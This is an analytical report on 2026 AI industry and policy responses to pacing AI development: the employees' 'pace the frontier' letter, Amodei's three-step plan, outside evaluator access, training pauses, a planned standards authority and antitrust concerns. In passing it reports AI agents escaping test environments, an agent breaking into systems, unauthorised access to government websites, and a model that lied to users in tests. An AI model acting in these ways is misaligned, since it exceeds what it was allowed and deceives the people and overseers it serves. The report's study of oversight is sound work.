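By a count at the time, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, along with 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. That was 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These percentages are rough because they rely on employee numbers from LinkedIn. A substantial number of Meta employees also signed, but xAI was absent. Anthropic's employees were therefore the most willing to sign, though about half the signatures came from other companies.

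The letter had support from company leaders as well as staff. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

The letter appeared soon after the break-in but did not mention it. It was about automated AI research, which Anthropic had written about in June, arguing that its models already wrote most of its code and that nobody had the tools to slow the resulting acceleration. The Next Web also lists a call for a coordinated industry slowdown among Anthropic's actions in the first half of the year. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its June research as support for the same request.

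Anthropic can therefore fairly claim to have raised the letter's subject before the accident, but its research alone had not led to such a letter. The break-in probably helps explain why so many people at competing companies were ready to sign in late July, because it gave them a recent case of a developer losing control of its own systems.

### What Amodei added

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He also linked to the employees' letter and named his plan after its title.

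Amodei openly built on the accident and the letter when he discussed slowing down. He also noted that people had proposed a pause as early as 2023, but he thought it had made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Anthropic also faced pressure from its own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned that week and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads some of the company's safety work, publicly agreed with him. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, had left two weeks earlier. Their protests may have influenced Amodei's timing, but he did not give them as a reason.

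His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

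Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. This was the main thing Amodei added to a debate already under way. The employees had asked a government to prepare for a slowdown, while he promised something his own company could do and competitors could match.

### How his competitors replied

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

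Musk responded to the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown by writing "Dario is right", but he did not commit xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Musk also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so he had a commercial reason to be polite. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the call.

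Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. But Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments, even though such market incentives should have produced adequate controls by then. Zuckerberg could reply that those failures gave companies the incentive to improve.

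President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. His rejection mattered most for the second and third steps of Amodei's plan, because Amodei had acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support. The White House Accord of 29 September included outside auditors but did not limit the pace of development.

The employees' phrase spread further after Amodei used it. In mid-September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how Europe could support efforts to "pace the frontier". The phrase had been public since July, so its spread to heads of companies and governments in mid-September is some evidence that Amodei's essay increased its reach.

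### The evaluators OpenAI promised to match

Altman's promise is the best evidence in this episode that Anthropic influenced a competitor, because he made it within hours, repeated a distinctive phrase and credited its source.

Both companies already had experience with outside evaluation, however. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic had been building a three-level access system since 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had suggested only that developers engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review.

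OpenAI had gone further in practice by trying out embedded evaluators soon after the break-in, a month before Amodei proposed them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Amodei's proposal added that evaluators would be permanent and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

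That right was hard to settle. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The two companies eventually agreed to considerably different terms.

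| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | A set topic for each assessor, such as one large training run for METR |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague in risk work | Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
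| Not available | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal messages on Slack, among other things |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI may redact confidential information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. None of the four assessors was to check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices, which was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's plan. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the company's control over access.

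Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the company was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they had worked closely with outside evaluators, and the published terms support their claim. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI's assessors can also ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

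Anthropic's record is also mixed. Only METR has the highest level of access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, the month of Amodei's pledge, Anthropic decided not to give the British government's AI institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that neither company has provided full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

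OpenAI said in November that its assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman made his promise 17 days before OpenAI signed the Accord, so the Accord cannot explain it. But the Accord could explain the November programme, since OpenAI needed an outside auditor in any case and the Accord does not require employee-like access. The company was also under pressure from California, which sued it that week over what the state called a "loss of control".

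OpenAI would probably have brought in outside assessors of some kind even without Anthropic. Anthropic's influence is clearest in OpenAI's public promise of employee-like access, which it has not yet delivered. By September Anthropic was both careful and powerful, so Altman's quick reply does not show which of the two he was responding to.

### Amodei's explanation of the race to the top

In November, Amodei (2026) gave his account of how Anthropic influences its competitors in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and after a few do, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

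Losing recruits to Anthropic could well lead competitors to change their safety practices, since developers compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei named no competitor and no practice, so outsiders can't check his claim. Mowshowitz also points out that people who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they came for a safety practice when they came for something else. Better evidence would be a dated change at a competitor whose managers said that losing recruits had prompted it.

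Amodei also acknowledged that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. That record includes one competitor's promise on evaluators, which was made quickly but had much weaker terms when it came due.

### Which companies have slowed down

OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to do so. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents of its own. For several weeks it also stopped using some higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Most of that training had resumed by the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic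 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. It said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved good at lying to users in tests.

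These decisions meet the test of giving something up, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic. The first pause came before Amodei's essay. The later decisions came as OpenAI was disclosing more incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites, and after it had found problems with the cancelled model in its own tests. OpenAI therefore had good reason to stop regardless of what Amodei wrote.

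On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

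If Amodei's account is right, this is the only slowdown in the episode not directly explained by an accident at the company. It also counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, which was that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Six weeks is a meaningful delay if, as Amodei says, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

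Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market listing, so some investors had bought shares without knowing about it. Outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what would have happened in November without the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends. The shorter wait fits the problem he describes, since a company that waited three months alone could lose its place at the frontier.

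No competitor is known to have copied the delay or the waiting period, though only a few weeks had passed since the announcement. Within hours of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limits on how capable AI may become compared with people, and for safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before passing each new level. OpenAI also published figures showing how well its models predict text, a commercially sensitive measure of their progress. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* points out that Anthropic's delay echoed earlier ones at OpenAI. OpenAI has as good a claim as Anthropic to have gone first on slowing down, though not on evaluators.

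Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Nothing about these releases suggests that Hassabis's endorsement of the appeal held back Google's products. They don't prove that Google ignored the appeal, however, because a company can release finished models while slowing work on the next ones.

### Governments that responded to the incidents

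In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics website in June. His government reviewed the incident and accepted all 18 recommendations. When it released them on 10 November, it announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them.

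Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The government has not yet said when the duties will begin, which companies they will cover or how large the penalties will be.

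Australia is a useful comparison because its government had a reason to act on AI agents that did not depend on Amodei or the employees. It had to answer for a breach and considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Each of the six duties also reflects a recommendation that a parliamentary committee made in October. The committee wrote a month after Amodei's essay, so he may have influenced some of its proposals, but the incident is the simpler explanation for why the government acted.

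The accident put AI safety on Australia's legislative agenda, and the government then chose its remedies largely from measures that developers and other lawmakers had already made familiar. Safety frameworks began with METR and Anthropic, and independent evaluation was already part of company pledges and European rules.

California moved sooner. On 18 September, six days after the essay, Governor Newsom ordered experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months and to advance a "kill switch" for rogue models. A kill switch was not one of Amodei's three steps and is an obvious answer to agents that escape their developers' control, so the order may not have been a response to his essay, despite the timing.

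Before the break-in, Anthropic had raised the issue of how fast AI helps to build its successors. Governments have been slower to take up this part of the debate. Amodei's waiting period would require an act of Congress, and none of Australia's six duties would limit how fast a company may develop its next model.

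## Industry standards bodies and who is left out

Amodei's September essay also asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing a body that could write them. Standards bodies write common rules for testing, reporting or auditing. Their members can influence competitors that never chose to imitate them, because customers or governments may later require every supplier to meet the standard.

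### What a company gains by writing the standard

The companies that write a standard choose its definitions, its tests and the date it takes effect, and everyone else has to adapt. Suppose three developers agree that every "frontier model" must pass a test of whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon. A company that used a lot of computing power to train a mediocre model would be covered if they define a frontier model by training compute, but not if they define it by scores on capability tests.

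One of the three already has a suitable test, so they adopt it. The test assumes that the developer can see what users ask and block dangerous requests, as a company can when it runs its model on its own servers. A company that lets customers download its model can't do this, so it may fail however careful it was before release. The three then give everyone four months to comply. The company that supplied the test has almost nothing to do, while a competitor that needs eight months must delay its next model or sell it without a certificate.

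Audit costs burden small companies most. A $5 million annual audit would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October, but 5% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales.

AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model clears it. Its *Incumbent Advantage* overstates the signatories' head start by arguing that if the White House Accord became law, outsiders would have to pay for audits and internal teams that every signatory already has. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit, and only six of the twelve companies did not sign the Accord, so at least one signatory scored zero.

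Standards can also help companies that had no part in writing them. A small developer can use a ready-made test instead of inventing one, and a single certificate may satisfy many customers. The companies that write the standards must reveal some of their methods and may have to accept a test on which a competitor does better. How much these companies gain depends on how much their own practice differs from that of the companies left out.

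### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes technical reports, and in its first year it launched a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, partly with philanthropists' money.

In 2025, the safety frameworks of the Forum's members still used different terms for their thresholds and differed on substance. By METR's count, Amazon's was the only one of the six frameworks with no conditions for halting development. If the Forum had been setting standards effectively, its members would probably have agreed on at least that much. It could still have influence in other ways, such as through engineers' conversations about new attacks, which outsiders don't see.

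One participant in the Forum's work doubted that such organisations solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new institution. This is one anonymous opinion, relayed by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning another body with similar aims, which is consistent with that view. They may, however, want something the Forum was not built to do, such as certifying auditors.

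### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American testing organisation to examine the most capable models before developers could release them. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a great deal of computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokers. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea had come from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

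When a competitor openly credits its source, that is good evidence of influence. The source here was at Google DeepMind, one of the largest developers, though it ranks only third in the Future of Life Institute's index. However, the Trump administration was considering something similar at about the same time. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials were weighing an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government could soon converge on the idea. The dates are too close together to tell whether Hassabis influenced the officials or they influenced him.

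The project predates Amodei's essay. According to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), the three companies had held several working-group meetings since July, the latest in the week before the essay or just before it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing people familiar with the talks, also dates them to before the essay. Anthropic was therefore an early participant in a proposal that someone else had made.

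The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web did not verify the report independently. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working together and that the body is modelled on FINRA, but the details of its name, timetable and functions come from The Information's unnamed sources.

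According to 李's account of that report, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- clarify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit auditing organisations and individual auditors.

Clarifying old promises could matter because the White House and Seoul pledges left each company to decide what its promises meant. A joint body could replace a dozen convenient interpretations with a single strict one, or it could make a lenient interpretation look like an official standard.

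The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work and has done more than 40 evaluations, according to AI Central. Some members of the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

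The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. A broker whom FINRA expels generally loses that business. Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, arguing that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

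Altman says the leading developers must create a standards body even if the American government does not support one. This is reasonable as long as the alternative is no common standard at all, but less so if legislators treat the body as a reason to wait.

The choice of leaders would also affect its independence. People discussed for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

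METR first proposed safety frameworks, and Barnes's appointment would give it a role in the next stage. But METR also evaluates developers from the inside, so its founder would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do this work. Barring her from accreditation decisions would reduce the conflict of interest, but the companies would lose some of the expertise they would be hiring her for.

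The claim that the authority formally launched in early October is unconfirmed, so the authority is best treated as a plan. The companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably choose their auditors before the authority can accredit any. It might then be awkward for the authority to adopt criteria that those auditors would fail.

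### Who would be outside

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably be outside the first round of evaluation. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating. If Meta's models later met those benchmarks, the standards could apply to them. The working group had not decided who could become a member.

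A company left out of an evaluation avoids the cost and the risk of a bad result in the short term, but being left out of drafting the standard can hurt it later. A developer of open models, for example, might face no tests in 2027 and then find in 2028 that a bank will buy only models certified under a test written for companies that run their models on their own servers. The report does not make clear whether Meta wanted to join, but Zuckerberg's stated view that developers have enough incentives to be careful suggests that it may not have.

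Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". Cohere has an obvious interest here, because its framework scored 8%, the lowest in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and it would probably have to do more than most developers to meet a strict common standard. But Cohere also signed the European Union's code of practice, which independent experts drafted. That fits Gomez's account, since it shows that the company does not object to every set of rules for the most advanced models.

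Chinese developers have no part in the plan either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which described Amodei's proposed agreement as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei had written about widening America's lead over China. A standard that covers only American companies can still reduce the danger from their models, but it gives DeepSeek or Alibaba no reason to follow it.

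Some routes into standards-setting are more open. In 2026, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began work on a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invites government, universities and civil society to take part alongside industry. OpenAI also supports Appia, an initiative to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use, as it explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

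| Where companies write standards | Companies involved | Others involved | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta | None as members | xAI, Chinese developers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | No government oversight | Meta and many open-model developers, at least from the first evaluations |
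| White House Accord meetings | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The administration's AI task force | Microsoft, Amazon |
| INCITS committee | Open to industry | Government, universities, civil society | No group by design |

An open process does not guarantee equal influence. A large developer can send six engineers to every meeting, while a university may struggle to spare one. Open committees also tend to be slow, and in a field where the leading models change every few months, a smaller group can publish its tests first. If buyers adopt those tests, the open committee may have to start from them.

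Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the first three groups in the table. In a vote, the three would not be fully independent of each other, because Google's parent company owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power.

### The executive order that stalled

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. White House officials drafted an executive order for a regulator that government and industry would run jointly, but the draft did not advance. 李, relaying The Information's sources, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. If that is right, it is one of the clearest cases of companies blocking an AI policy.

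The joint regulator is the dropped proposal to consider under the veto test, and Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly objected to it. It is less certain that their objections are why it was dropped. According to Stan's account of the same report, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have withdrawn their support after hearing from Zuckerberg and Huang. But officials could also have disliked the draft for their own reasons. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, and with congressional elections due in November, the White House was not pushing for new AI rules.

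Later events strengthen the case a little. Within a week of The Information's report, Trump signed the Accord that Zuckerberg had drafted with Huang's help. It calls for outside auditors but creates no regulator and requires no government test before release. The objectors thus seem to have both blocked a proposal and helped write what the administration adopted instead. However, Trump already opposed regulation and would have found a one-page voluntary accord attractive whoever wrote it.

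An early copy of the order would help show whether Zuckerberg and Huang vetoed it, as would dated notes showing when its supporters in the administration changed their minds. If those supporters changed their minds before the two men objected, the objections were not a veto. If an official wrote that the order was dead because Meta and Nvidia would fight it, that would be strong evidence of a veto. For now, the evidence suggests that the two companies, which are very large but not known for leading on safety, probably influenced the outcome.

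If it was a veto, the result was odd for Meta, because three of its competitors may now write the definition of a frontier model without it. The White House told those competitors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved, and they went ahead with a private body. In a joint regulator, officials could have insisted that Meta and smaller developers have a say.

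### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which complicates any standards body that competitors run. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements that the authorities would normally not challenge. The Trump administration asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none when AI Central described the gap.

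Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate safety discussions between companies, "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning such discussions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver before the three companies talked about safety.

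Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law, was hostile to the request for an antitrust exemption. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He told an audience in Washington that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

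Ferguson's argument depends on combining a waiver with regulation. A waiver alone would let the leading companies slow down together, but competitors outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. The leading companies would be better protected if regulation also forced those competitors to slow down or pay for expensive tests. A voluntary standards body could have a similar effect if large customers refused to buy uncertified models. His suspicion is therefore more relevant to a standard that everyone must meet than to companies' discussions of it.

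Gomez objected to both parts, writing that rules for such an important technology should not come from a few "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Lawmakers have also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Several other critics think the waiver is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Anthropic about a prompt that makes chatbots give instructions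 for making a poison, without either company disclosing prices or plans.

The analogy covers much less of what Amodei wants. Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see an agreement to slow development as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

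Amodei and OpenAI may therefore both be right. Companies probably do not need a waiver to share attack methods or agree how to report an accident, but they might well need one to agree that nobody will begin training a larger model before March. The difficult cases lie between these. If the new authority required 60 days of outside testing before every release, the rule would also delay every member's product by up to two months, and a customer could argue that the delay was its real purpose.

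On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. Most of the alleged coordination happened on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's essay, but the complaint traces it to the employees' letter in July, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

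The plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of such an agreement. Musk made no commitments on xAI's behalf, Google then released four models in the autumn, and no competitor is known to have copied Anthropic's later delay. These facts make Anthropic's influence over the pace of development look small, and they also help all four companies in court.

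The Accord may give companies some legal cover, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this promise could work as the waiver Amodei wanted and might be the most important part of the document. The administration would at least find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings the president had asked them to hold. But the Accord is not a law and does not stop customers from suing.

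Some companies evidently still wanted more protection a week after signing. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. They were asking for more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, which adds support to Ferguson's suspicion.

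A company that wants certainty without new legislation can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge the plan. The safest plan would cover only a narrow subject, such as testing methods or incident reports, and leave each company to decide when to train and release its models. Competition law therefore gives the planned authority a reason to keep the pace of development off its agenda, even if none of its founders objects to discussing it.
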